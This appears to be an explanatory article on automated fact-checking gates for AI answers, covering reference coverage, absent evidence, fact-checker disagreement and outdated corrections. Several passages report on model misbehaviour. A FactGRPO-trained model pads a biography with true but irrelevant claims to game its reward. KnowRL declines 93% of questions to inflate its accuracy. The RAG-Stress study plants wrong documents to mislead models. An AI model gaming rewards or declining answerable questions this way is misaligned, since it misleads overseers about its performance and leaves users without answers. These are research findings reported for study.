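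The corroboration tests are even less conclusive. Raja gave one chain in each pair an artificially low grade, then checked whether a matching statement elsewhere would raise it. The grade rose in all 603 pairs from the standard and Simple English Wikipedias. Raja acknowledges that editors often write Simple English articles by simplifying the standard ones, so many of these pairs probably shared an original source. In eight further tests, including one with a shared original source, the software correctly left the grade unchanged, but it could detect a shared source only when its records showed the connection.

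Two physics textbooks with different authors and publishers gave a fairer test, and the software raised the grade in all 104 matching pairs. Raja did not use the textbooks to test cases where the software should have refused to raise the grade. The software would also accept a mistake that both authors had learned as students, since neither book would list the lecture or textbook the mistake came from.

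## When the reference says nothing

Counting independent sources only helps if at least one source mentions the claim. For many claims in an AI answer, the gate finds none, so it needs a rule for interpreting the absence.

### Contradicted, not found and not searchable

A claim can lack support for three quite different reasons, shown here with the Teixeira draft and an invented claim about his schooldays.

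| Finding | Example | What the gate can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | Wikipedia gives a different citizenship date | The claim is false if Wikipedia is right |
| Searched for and not found | No passage mentions charitable donations | It depends on whether Wikipedia would mention them |
| Not searchable | His school's records exist only on paper | Nothing |

An archive that is offline or behind a paywall also belongs in the last row. VeriScore's "unsupported" label covers all three.

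Contradictions are rare in practice. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory. They drew 1,000 articles at random, took up to ten claims from each, and found Wikipedia articles on 567 of the subjects. For those subjects, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2% and left 30.5% unsettled, or about 25 unsettled claims for every contradicted one.

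Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the main problem is missing evidence, not false claims. The 1.2% figure is weak evidence for this conclusion, because Wikipedia is unlikely to contradict an invented detail about an obscure person. The unsettled claims probably include both true statements and inventions, in unknown proportions.

AI judges also confuse missing evidence with contradiction. In a sample of 99 verdicts, the judge marked 33 claims as contradicted, but a human annotator counted only 24.

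### When silence is evidence against a claim

Suppose a model drafts two claims about an invented person, Anna Reed: that she was a British prime minister, and that she sat on a village council. The gate searches Wikipedia and finds neither claim. Wikipedia lists every British prime minister, so the first claim is almost certainly false. But it covers very few village councillors, so failing to find the second claim is almost no evidence against it.

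Stephens (2011) shows in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* that failing to find evidence lowers the probability of a claim whenever that evidence would be more likely to turn up if the claim were true than if it were false. If there are no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin, a bear probably hasn't visited. But the missing tracks mean nothing if a friend always covers them up, or if nobody looked.

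For a gate, let $a$ be the share of similar claims that are true, $m$ the chance of finding a supporting passage if the claim is true, and $n$ the chance of finding one if it is false. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that the claim is true are

$$\frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-m}{1-n}$$

The table assumes that 90% of the drafted claims are true and that the reference never supports a false one ($n = 0$). The values of $m$ are illustrative.

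| Claimed office | Chance of finding support if true | Probability that the claim is true after finding none |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister | 99.9% | 1% |
| Member of parliament | 95% | 31% |
| Mayor of a small town | 50% | 82% |
| Village councillor | 2% | 90% |

The result depends on both the reference and the gate's search. If the search misses a fifth of the relevant passages, $m$ for the prime minister falls to about 80%, and the claim still has a 64% chance of being true. Looking up the list of prime ministers directly would work better.

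People also infer that a claim is false because they haven't seen it in the news. The philosopher Sandy Goldberg, in an essay for the Illinois Times, describes a friend who refused to believe that extreme world poverty had fallen, reasoning that he would have heard about it. Goldberg accepts this reasoning for a claim that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed, but not for claims about conditions in the local prison, which a reader's usual news outlets may never cover.

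*The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) lists Goldberg's conditions for trusting the inference that a claim is false because one hasn't heard it reported. Some source must cover the subject reliably, have had enough time to report the claim, and have reported nothing. The person making the inference must also be someone who would have received the report. A check that searches an encyclopedia an hour after a minister resigns fails the time condition.

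Even a well-placed source can leave out something important. Pliny the Younger described the 79 AD eruption of Vesuvius in detail without mentioning the destruction of Pompeii.

### Complete lists and partial ones

A reference's silence is strongest as evidence when the reference contains a complete list that covers the whole question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the official index of all papers doesn't include the phrase, the answer is no. If the only evidence is the top 20 search results, or a complete index of just one track, the answer is unknown.

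They tested three small models on 5,000 invented cases like this. When the evidence was too incomplete to answer the question and the models had no special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" in 37% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 41% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Larger models may do better.

The models struggled most when only the type of source indicated whether a list was complete. In the four main versions of the prompt, they recognised complete lists at least 82% of the time but partial lists at most 28% of the time. The same weakness appeared with real conference proceedings. When Min, Edemacu and colleagues removed some of the titles, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered "unknown" only 20% of the time under the plain prompt.

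Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt reduced wrong answers but increased needless "unknown" answers, especially for Qwen. Qwen's wrong "no" answers fell from 27% to 13%, while its needless "unknown" answers rose from 13% to 31%. Gemma's wrong answers fell from 45% to 31%, while its needless "unknown" answers rose by only about one percentage point.

A gate retrieves only a few passages, and this partial list can't justify a statement such as "there is no record of Teixeira's donations".

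### The same biographies against two references

Amatya and colleagues measured how much the choice of reference changes the results. They mainly set out to test five published methods for training language models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce the published results for any of the five.

They then applied all five training methods to one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and compared the results with the original model's. The tests included short factual questions, general instructions and requests for biographies. For the longer answers, VeriScore checked each claim against ten web search results.

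No method produced a substantial improvement. FactGRPO gained less than two points on a combined measure of precision and detail in biographies, and only after the researchers excluded irrelevant claims. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, 37%, because its biographies averaged only three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. The methods may work better at full scale, since the researchers used a small, old model and trained it once with each method, using less computing power than the method's inventors did.

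Next, the researchers rechecked the claims in 489 sets of biographies against each person's Wikipedia article. Precision fell by about 20 points for every model that wrote at length. For the untrained model, it fell from 35% to 14%. Before the recheck, those models had differed by at most about seven points.

Changing the reference also changed how the methods ranked. FLAME and FactGRPO scored slightly below the untrained model when checked against the web, but above it when checked against Wikipedia. A developer choosing a method could have reached opposite conclusions from the same biographies, depending on which reference they used.

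Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all of those that Wikipedia did. Some of this gap comes from how the researchers searched Wikipedia. They used a 2023 copy, looked only at the person's own article, and matched keywords against passages of 25 words. This search could have missed newer facts, facts in other articles and facts worded differently.

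### What the human audit found

Two members of the team also checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They judged whether the retrieved evidence supported each claim, and did not use their own knowledge. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled for web support, so even people found the task difficult.

Where both annotators agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. The search results supported about a third of the rejected claims, and the checker missed that support. The untrained model's biographies averaged 15.6 rejected claims each. If the audit's rate applied to all of them, a gate would have wrongly withheld five or six supported claims per biography. This estimate is rough because the researchers balanced the sample across types of verdict rather than drawing it at random.

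In the 65% figure, a true claim counted as correctly rejected if the search results had no evidence for it. So probably more than a third of the rejected claims were true.

The figures from Amatya and colleagues imply that VeriScore passed fewer than a tenth of the unsupported claims, whereas it passed half of them in Zheng and colleagues' test. Part of the difference may be that Amatya and colleagues' audit left out the claims on which people disagreed, which were probably the hardest. A developer can't assume that either error rate will carry over to a new gate.

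### True claims that don't answer the question

When a model lacks information about a subject, it can fill the answer with true statements about something else. Amatya and colleagues asked a model trained with FactGRPO for a biography of Diego Suarez, a garden designer. The model replied that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named three famous designers.

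FactGRPO's training reward encourages such answers. If a response contains $T$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, the main part of the reward is

$$\frac{S}{1+T}$$

A response with 13 claims, all supported, earns 13/14, or about 0.93, as the Suarez answer did. A plain "I don't know" contains no claims and earns zero. The full reward also includes a relevance term, but it adds at most 0.1, so padding an answer still raises its reward.

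In the sample of biographies, the reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its score without doing the intended task better. Their data are less clear on whether the reward led models to add such claims. About 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained irrelevant claims, at the low end of the range for models that wrote at length, where the highest figure was 46%.

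Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general instructions. These drops probably overstate the effect, because human annotators agreed with the automatic filter on 99% of the claims it kept as relevant but only 55% of those it removed.

A gate can have the same problem without any training. If it removes every unsupported claim about Suarez and keeps the remarks about soil, the remaining text is true but doesn't answer the question. The gate should check relevance after filtering and, if nothing useful remains, show the reader a notice that it found no answer.

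### Who and what references leave out

Gaps in a reference are not random, so the claims a gate withholds are not random either. Saeed and Razniewski built their collection by starting with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then having the model write about the subjects each article linked to. Subjects more links away from Bush were generally less well documented.

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported, for those subjects | Claims contradicted |
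|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 85% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 67% | 73% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 51% | 56% | 1.0% |

Based on the product of the two middle columns, a gate that relied on Wikipedia would pass roughly 78% of claims about subjects two links away and 29% of claims about subjects six links away. Withholding more claims about obscure subjects would be partly justified, because models tend to know less about them. But the gate would also remove more true claims, and the shorter answers could make a subject seem less important than it is.

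Coverage also differed by region. When another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote about the US civil rights movement, Wikipedia had articles on 83% of its subjects, compared with 70% for Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Even among the subjects with articles, Wikipedia left 25% of the claims about Dutch colonisation unsettled, against 17% for civil rights. The evidence was in English, so a fact recorded only in Dutch or Indonesian would have counted as missing.

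Saeed and Razniewski point to documented biases in Wikipedia towards Western subjects and men, and against poorer countries. They also cite an earlier collection of facts drawn from an AI model's memory, which represented women better than Wikipedia does. If the same is true of a chatbot's drafts, a check that requires support from Wikipedia would partly undo that improvement, even if it applied the same rule to every claim.

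News archives have different gaps. In the Illinois Times, Goldberg notes that many people still expect the level of local coverage that existed before local outlets closed. He also notes that people misjudged how common sexual harassment was at British universities because they expected the press to report it. A gate that searched news archives for such cases could mistake a lack of reporting for a lack of incidents.

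When developers copy a reference and reuse it, the copy does not cover later events. The 2023 copy of Wikipedia in the biography test could not support a claim about anything that happened in 2024, however well documented. A live web search reduces this problem, though the first reports of an event may all come from one source.

### Withholding, attributing and searching further

Withholding an unsupported claim is most justified when the claim could do serious harm if false. If a draft accuses a named person of a crime and no source mentions the accusation, leaving it out is clearly right. If it stayed in the answer, the person might never find out they had been accused.

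Models can also learn to withhold only the part of an answer they have no evidence for. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material that covered only some parts of three-part questions. The three parts of one question were whether an overseas degree qualified a student for a course, what English test score the student needed, and whether an average of 70% was enough.

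Without special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the material didn't cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 90%. Adding one sentence of instructions, to use only the material and point out any gaps, reduced the rates to 0% for Claude and 6% for Llama. Claude still answered every part that the material covered, while Llama withheld answers for 7% of them.

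The remaining errors were harder to notice. A model told that "many job sites prohibit bots" might answer a question about using a bot with a flat "no". When Mohammadi replaced the AI judge with a stronger one, the share of covered answers with an added or exaggerated claim rose from 2% to 17% for Claude and from 8% to 19% for Llama. The test had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but it suggests that a gate can prevent most gap-filling and still let exaggerations through.

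The risk on the other side is that a system learns to withhold almost everything. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

This exceeds 1 only when $p$ is above two thirds, so the model does better by declining every question where its confidence is below that.

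Amatya and colleagues tested the released version of KnowRL on 500 difficult questions. It declined 93% of them, compared with 10% for the model it was built from. Its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% even though its correct answers fell from nine to two, because the score excluded declined questions. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33. That reduction could be worth losing some correct answers in medical advice, but perhaps not in a pub quiz.

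Some measures penalise a system for correctly withholding an answer. Mohammadi tested 20 responses with RAGAS, a common tool for measuring whether an answer stays within its source material. RAGAS marked down all 20, including five that he had judged free of unsupported claims. It treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported claim because the source material doesn't state it. A developer who relied on this score could train a model to hide gaps in its evidence.

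When a weaker source supports the claim, the answer can attribute the claim to that source instead of stating it as fact or leaving it out. If Anna Reed's own website mentions her time on the village council, the answer can say that she served on the council, according to her website. If the claim came only from the model's memory, there is no source to attribute it to, and adding "reportedly" would falsely suggest that someone had reported it.

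The gate can instead state what it searched. "Wikipedia's article on Teixeira does not mention charitable donations" is accurate and lets the reader judge how much the omission matters. "There is no evidence that he donated" is a much stronger claim, and a search of one article doesn't justify it. If the gate could not search for a claim, the note needs different wording, such as "the council's records are not online". Notes on every minor detail would make an answer tedious, so they are best kept for claims that matter to the question.

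Widening the reference recovers some of the true claims that a gate would otherwise lose. If every article in Saeed and Razniewski's random sample contained the same number of claims, Wikipedia alone would support about 39% of all the claims. They also searched 133 selected websites, including other encyclopedias, government sites and news agencies. These sites had usable evidence on 311 of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article, and supported 58% of the claims about those 311. Using these sites wherever Wikipedia had no article would raise the share of supported claims to about 57%.

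An unrestricted web search would probably support more claims, but it would also let in pages like Germain's hot-dog post. Adding sources that suit the claim is safer. For Anna Reed, that would be the village council's list of past members. If the list is complete for the years in question, it can confirm or disprove the claim, which a larger encyclopedia probably could not do.

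## When fact-checkers or sources disagree

A gate that searches more widely for evidence will also find more disagreement among sources. Trained fact-checkers don't always reach the same verdict on the same claim either, so some claims may have no single right verdict for software to reproduce.

### How often fact-checkers agree

Most studies compare American organisations that publish ratings. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" through "half true" to "pants on fire", which it uses only for false claims that are also ridiculous. *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker gives one Pinocchio for shading the facts and four for the worst falsehoods.

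Fact-checkers' highest agreement rates come from research on political advertising. Amazeen (2015) defended fact-checking against academic critics in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, partly with a study that found fact-checkers highly consistent. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* gives figures that appear to come from the same research. In the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, at least two of three organisations (PolitiFact, the Fact Checker and FactCheck.org) checked each of 150 claims in 65 advertisements. They agreed on 95% to 100% of these claims, depending on the year and the organisations compared.

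These figures don't measure how wrong each organisation thought a claim was. Amazeen told Poynter (2017) that she had treated all degrees of inaccuracy alike because the organisations' rating scales don't match. One Pinocchio, for example, doesn't consistently mean "mostly true".

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared the degrees of truth that PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker assigned to statements. Both had checked only one statement in ten. They agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less often on statements in the "half true" or "mostly false" range. A preliminary version had reported "completely opposite" ratings for 14 of 70 statements, which led to headlines about incompetent fact-checkers. Poynter traced that number to Lim's decision to cut each scale in half. If PolitiFact rated a claim "mostly false" and the *Post*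 gave it two Pinocchios, the ratings were close but fell on opposite sides of the cut. On the full scales, neither organisation had rated a claim true that the other rated false.

In *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to find claims that both PolitiFact and Snopes, a site that investigates online rumours, had checked between 2016 and August 2022. Of Snopes's 11,639 claims, 749 matched a PolitiFact claim. The two sites gave 521 of these (70%) the same rating, and the researchers read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed.

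| Reason | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more categories | 98 | It can label a claim "satire" or "scam" |
| Different focus | 59 | Congress's 21% pay rise: false because salaries hadn't changed, or mostly false because office budgets had risen |
| Different claims | 57 | Five people died during the US Capitol riot (true); only one person died that day (false) |
| Different dates | 13 | The rapper DMX had a Covid vaccine days before his heart attack: unproven, then false three days later |
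| Contradiction | 1 | Ben Carson wanted to strip illegal immigrants who voted of citizenship |

Carson, a Republican politician, wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim mostly true. PolitiFact thought it could mean any American and rated the claim mostly false.

Lee and colleagues count only one contradiction between the sites, which is generous. Snopes readers would learn that the claim about the pay rise was false, while PolitiFact readers would learn that it had some truth to it. Excluding the 57 pairs of different claims, which the matching software paired by mistake, the sites gave the same rating 75% of the time. The verdicts also weren't always independent, since PolitiFact's article about DMX cited the one on Snopes.

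*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) examined Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency. The *Washington Post*'s database of more than 30,000 false or misleading statements included 77% of the 513 that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. Where the two fact-checkers' ratings could be compared, their correlation was only 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. The *Post* gave four Pinocchios to Trump's claim that he had won awards for environmental protection. PolitiFact rated it half true because he had received one for donating land.

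Markowitz and colleagues report that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed almost completely on whether statements were true or false. Only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact considered true or mostly true appeared in the *Post*'s database. But the database left out statements that the *Post* considered true, so it couldn't be used to identify cases where only PolitiFact found a falsehood.

In all these studies, the organisations chose what to check, and they mostly chose dubious claims. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 articles, many of which Facebook's software had flagged as possibly misleading. The fact-checkers researched each article and labelled it true, false, misleading or impossible to tell. All three chose the same label for 49% of the articles,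 two agreed on 42%, and all three differed on 9%. These figures imply that any two fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of the articles on average. Their more detailed accuracy scores correlated at 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones.

Many claims in AI answers are easier to settle than the ones in these articles. Two fact-checkers would rarely disagree about where Glover Teixeira was born, so a claim like that has one right verdict to automate. There is often no single right choice between "half true" and "mostly false", so a gate works better without such grades.

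### Objections to fact-checking that also apply to software

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, doubt that political claims have clear verdicts. They object that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events have happened. They also criticise how fact-checkers choose which statements to check. They argue that these practices assume facts are unambiguous, leaving no room for genuine political debate about them.

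Amazeen replied that some of their examples came from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, which skewed their own sample. She added that fact-checking remains useful as long as politicians unambiguously deceive people. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) answered that agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since fact-checkers could agree because they share a political bias. He also accused her of ignoring claims about the future and about the causes of political and economic events.

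Uscinski is right that agreement among fact-checkers isn't proof, for the same reason that two newspapers relying on the same source don't corroborate each other. But bias is an unlikely explanation when fact-checkers agree that congressional salaries didn't change, because anyone can look up the salaries. It is more plausible when they agree about whether a tax cut caused an economic boom. Suomalainen, Nykänen and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-Checking in Journalism*, still list the problem of causal claims among three deep-rooted challenges for the field.

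The objection about choosing claims matters less for a gate, which can check every factual claim in a draft. Compound statements are still a problem, because a gate splits claims that fact-checkers rate together. *The epistemic status of reproducibility in political fact-checking* (Fernández-Roldán and Teira, 2024) gives an example from Newtral, a Spanish fact-checker. The claim was that "Le Pen and Podemos", meaning parties of the French far right and the Spanish left, had voted in the European Parliament against a liberal proposal to recognise Juan Guaidó as president of Venezuela. Newtral rated the whole sentence "misleading". Three other parties had joined the liberals in making the proposal, and other parties had also voted against it.

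A gate would probably split this sentence into two claims, one about who made the proposal and one about who opposed it. It could find support for both and still pass the sentence, even though it falsely implies that only two parties objected. To catch this, the gate needs to check the whole sentence after checking the parts.

A statistical claim can also be true by one measure and false by another. Newtral compared percentages when it accepted a claim that Andalusia had "the same number of graduates" as countries like Germany, but totals when it accepted a claim that Andalusia had created more jobs than any other Spanish region. Either measure may be reasonable, but an answer should state which one it uses. Otherwise almost any comparison can pass the gate on whichever measure favours it.

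A gate can verify that a central bank has forecast a fall in inflation next year, and attribute the forecast to the bank, but it can't verify that inflation will fall.

PolitiFact's journalists also ask whether a claim can be read another way and how they handled similar claims before, according to the American Press Institute. Both questions would work for a gate. If two reasonable readings lead to different verdicts, the gate can rewrite the claim to remove the ambiguity. In Carson's case, it could quote the word "anyone".

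### Crowds and AI checkers

Allen and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people could do some of this work. They recruited 1,128 Americans online, and each rated the accuracy of 20 of the articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers then averaged the ratings within small, politically balanced groups.

When people could see who had published an article, the average of eight ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than the 0.62 correlation among the fact-checkers. With 22 ratings, the correlation was 0.66, significantly higher than the fact-checkers' 0.62. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025) cites several other experiments in which fairly small groups of non-experts were about as accurate as experts.

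The comparison favours the crowd, because the crowd was compared with the average of three fact-checkers, which is a steadier target than any one of them, while the figure of 0.62 compares the fact-checkers individually. It therefore doesn't show that 22 strangers are better than a professional. A crowd of 26 gave a randomly chosen true article a higher score than a randomly chosen untrue one 86% of the time. For articles on which the fact-checkers had disagreed, this fell to between 74% and 78%. That is reliable enough to help decide which articles to check first, but not what to publish.

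Averaging works because people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Asking one AI judge the same question 26 times would remove some random variation but leave any misconception in place. Judges from different model families would approximate a crowd better, though they may have learned some of the same errors.

Disagreement among fact-checkers also limits how well any AI checker can score against them. On these 207 articles, no set of verdicts could match the individual fact-checkers more than about 80% of the time on average, which is the score for choosing each article's most common label. The narrower task of judging whether a passage supports a claim has a similar limit, since the two annotators in Amatya and colleagues' audit also disagreed. Developers should therefore report both how often people agree with one another and how often the software agrees with them.

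In 2024, Fernández-Roldán and Teira wrote that automated checking worked mainly for simple statements in English on subjects with an agreed body of data, such as official statistics. Language models have improved greatly since then, but better models don't settle which claims to check, which references to use or how many verdicts to allow. Fernández-Roldán and Teira pointed out that researchers would still have to agree on those questions.

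High agreement with fact-checkers wouldn't show that an AI checker is politically neutral. In the crowd experiment, people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed with the fact-checkers more often, as did people who knew more about politics. The fact-checkers may have leaned towards the Democrats, or Republican raters may have been more willing to believe the false articles in this set. An AI checker trained on the fact-checkers' verdicts would reproduce the pattern in either case. A more direct test of neutrality would be to swap the parties in a claim and its evidence, then see whether the verdict changes.

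### When a document contradicts the model

A source can also conflict with what a model learned in training. In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a wrong document makes a model abandon a right answer. They asked 15 AI systems quiz questions without documents and noted which questions each system answered correctly. They then gave the systems passages with one statement edited to support a particular wrong answer. For a question whose answer was the video game *Tomb Raider*, the edited passage supported *Uncharted*.

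The systems answered under two instructions. The strict one told them to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the flexible one let them rely on their own knowledge if it conflicted with the documents. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that the systems replaced with the planted answer, averaged from results on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

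| Systems | Strict instruction | Flexible instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Seven large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four models trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

As expected, the strict instruction, which told the systems to believe the documents, led to more errors. On English medical exam questions, the large models accepted the planted answer 24% of the time under the strict instruction, and still did so 11% of the time under the flexible one, which let them overrule a document. The models trained to search were the easiest to mislead, which is a concern because search products need to handle unreliable pages. But these models also differed from the others in size and design, so the search training may not be the cause.

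The strict instruction could still be worthwhile if it made models correct more of their own mistakes. On the trivia questions with unedited passages, the large models were about equally accurate under both instructions. In a separate check of 500 questions, two small models adopted the planted answer more often under the strict instruction, by 14.0 and 9.7 percentage points. Zhou, Chen and colleagues could not establish that the strict instruction also led to more corrections.

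Even a small gain in corrections might justify the strict instruction, because documents are usually right. Suppose a model can answer 90% of 10,000 questions from memory, and the documents are wrong about 4% of them, independently of the model. In 360 cases, the model is right and the document is wrong. At GPT-5.6's rates on the trivia questions, the model would adopt the error in about 73 of those cases under the strict instruction and 30 under the flexible one, so the strict instruction would lose 43 more correct answers. In another 960 cases, the model is wrong and the document is right. The strict instruction would offset the loss if it led the model to correct 43 more of those, or about 4.5%.

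A gate can avoid part of this trade-off by separating two checks. The first is whether a passage supports a claim, which the judge should decide strictly from the passage, however mistaken it seems. The second is whether to believe the passage, and here the model's own knowledge can be a useful warning. If a model that is usually right about a subject contradicts the only document found, the gate should look for a second source before changing the answer.

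### Reporting a disputed number

When two sources give different numbers, the gate should first check that they are counting the same thing. The two verdicts on deaths at the Capitol, for example, are compatible because five people is more than one. Other conflicts are real, and they can occur even within a single reference, as in Wikipedia. The International Fact-Checking Network, which audits fact-checking organisations, recognises that evidence can conflict but, as Fernández-Roldán and Teira note, gives no advice on how to weigh it. Designers of a gate therefore need their own rule.

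Suppose that after an explosion at a port, the government says 12 people died and a doctors' union says 30. Neither has published a list of names. An AI answer could pick one number, give a range, or attribute each number to its source.

| Answer | If 12 died | If 30 died | If 45 died |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12 people died" | True | False | False |
| "Between 12 and 30 people died" | True | True | False |
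| "The government says 12 people died; a doctors' union says 30" | True | True | True |

Picking a number gives the reader the clearest answer and is the best choice when one source is much better placed to know. If the union published the names of 30 victims and reporters confirmed them with the families, the answer should be that at least 30 people died. Without such evidence, the choice would probably depend on a general grade for each source. A gate that graded governments above unions would then repeat the official number in every such dispute, including ones where the government had a reason to play down the deaths.

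Reporting conflicting counts as a range makes a claim that neither source has made, even though it looks neutral. Both counts could be too low if rescuers hadn't yet reached some of the bodies. The range also omits who gave which number, and a single unreliable source can widen it. If a blog claimed that 500 people had died, "between 12 and 500" would be useless. A range makes more sense when it comes from one source that explains its uncertainty, such as an investigator who has 12 confirmed deaths and 18 people still missing.

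When credible sources give numbers that can't be reconciled, the safest default is to attribute each number to its source, as in the BBC's example of the Trafalgar Square rally. The answer should include how each source counted, if known, because a count from hospital records deserves more weight than a guess.

The attributed answer is true in every column of the table, but this is partly a weakness, because the answer doesn't tell the reader how many people died. A gate that attributed everything could make nearly all its statements true without settling any disagreement. It could also make a weak claim look credible by placing it beside a strong one. The blog's claim of 500 deaths should be left out unless the blog has some evidence or the claim has itself become news.

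Each number also needs a date. Death tolls often rise for days after a disaster, so if the government's count of 12 is from Monday morning and the union's count of 30 is from Wednesday, both might have been accurate when announced, and there may be no dispute to report.

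## Corrections and outdated references

Some reports go out of date, as early death tolls do. Others are wrong from the start, and a newspaper can publish a correction when it finds the error. In both cases, a gate may keep checking answers against the old version it copied.

### How few errors newspapers correct

Scott Maier, who ran the accuracy surveys of American newspapers, also measured how often papers corrected their errors. Slate described the results in 2007. Using the same method, Maier's team collected 3,600 locally written articles from ten daily papers and asked a source in each article about errors. About 69% of the sources replied, reporting 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 articles. The papers had corrected 23 of those articles, or 1.9%. No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed articles.

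Editors can't correct errors they don't know about, and only about 11% of the sources who found an error told the newspaper. But reporting an error made little difference. The papers published corrections for four of the 130 sources who asked (3.1%), compared with about 1.7% of the flawed articles whose sources didn't complain. With numbers this small, the difference could be chance.

In Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected*, Maier suggests that some sources may not have known whom to contact and some journalists may have ignored complaints to avoid publicly admitting a mistake. Maier wrote in *Our process for online corrections needs serious correcting* (2009) that most American editors and reporters nevertheless believed a correction "always" follows a detected error. That year, the ombudsman of *The Washington Post* found a backlog of hundreds of correction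 requests, a few from 2004.

Maier relied on the articles' sources to identify errors and, to limit disputes, counted only errors in "hard" facts such as names and addresses. Some sources were probably still wrong, but that can't explain the low correction rate. Even if half of the 1,220 articles were right, the papers would have corrected fewer than 4% of the rest.

Most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong age or job title. But such errors matter more for a gate than for a newspaper reader, because ages and job titles are the sort of claims a gate checks.

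The lack of a correction is almost no evidence that an article is right. About 49.1% of the articles that sources reviewed had an error, compared with 48.6% of those that the papers had not corrected.

### Why correction counts make poor grades

A developer who grades news outlets might assume that an outlet with many corrections is less reliable. Clark Hoyt, then public editor of *The New York Times*, made a similar inference when he called the paper's misspelt names a cancer that "appears to be getting worse". The *Times* had corrected 269 misspelt names by early August 2007.

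Slate thought the corrections were more likely a sign of rigour. The *Times* published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, by which time it was inviting complaints by email and a free phone line. Nobody measured its error rate in both years, so the increase doesn't prove Slate right. But surveys of other papers suggest that more than one *Times* article in nine contained an error in 1982. If so, the share of flawed articles could not have risen ninefold, and at least part of the increase probably came from correcting more of the errors.

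Two invented newspapers, the Courier and the Echo, show why the count is ambiguous. Each publishes 5,000 articles and 20 corrections a year.

| | Courier | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with an error | 40 | 2,000 |
| Share of those corrected | 50% | 1% |
| Corrections published | 20 | 20 |
| Flawed articles left uncorrected | 20 | 1,980 |

The number of corrections a paper publishes is its number of flawed articles multiplied by the share it corrects, and outsiders can see only the corrections. If the Echo hired an editor who raised the share it corrects to 10%, it would publish 200 corrections a year. If a gate scored papers by their corrections, the Echo would then score lower for improving, and other papers would have a reason to stop admitting mistakes.

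An outside audit can tell the two papers apart with a small sample. If auditors checked 100 random articles from each, they would expect to find about one flawed article in the Courier and 40 in the Echo. Without an audit, a gate should not use correction counts to grade outlets. A sudden rise in corrections at one outlet is worth investigating if the outlet hasn't changed how it handles complaints.

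### Where a correction gets lost

Individual corrections are much more useful than the total number of corrections, provided they reach the system that checks the AI's answers. Suppose a local paper reports on Monday that a town's library will close on June 1, then publishes a correction on Wednesday giving the real date, July 1.

A gate that checks answers against the original article can miss a correction to it. Maier found that nearly all printed corrections also appeared in the newspapers' electronic archives, but one newspaper failed to attach a correction to the online story. Even when a note appears at the foot of the article, a gate that retrieves only a few passages may retrieve a paragraph with a wrong date but not the note. If the newspaper instead changes the date without adding a note, new answers will be right, but the gate will have no sign that its old ones were wrong.

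Other websites may have copied the article on Monday and not updated their copies after the correction. A gate that counts pages could then find three pages with June 1 and one with July 1, and wrongly choose June 1, even though the page with July 1 comes from the only paper that did any reporting.

The search index is another copy, and it keeps Monday's text until the system next visits the page. Some services also store answers to common questions to avoid generating them again, so the wrong date can remain in those answers after the index is updated. People who asked on Tuesday have already read the wrong date, and one of them may have put it in a newsletter, which a search system can later find.

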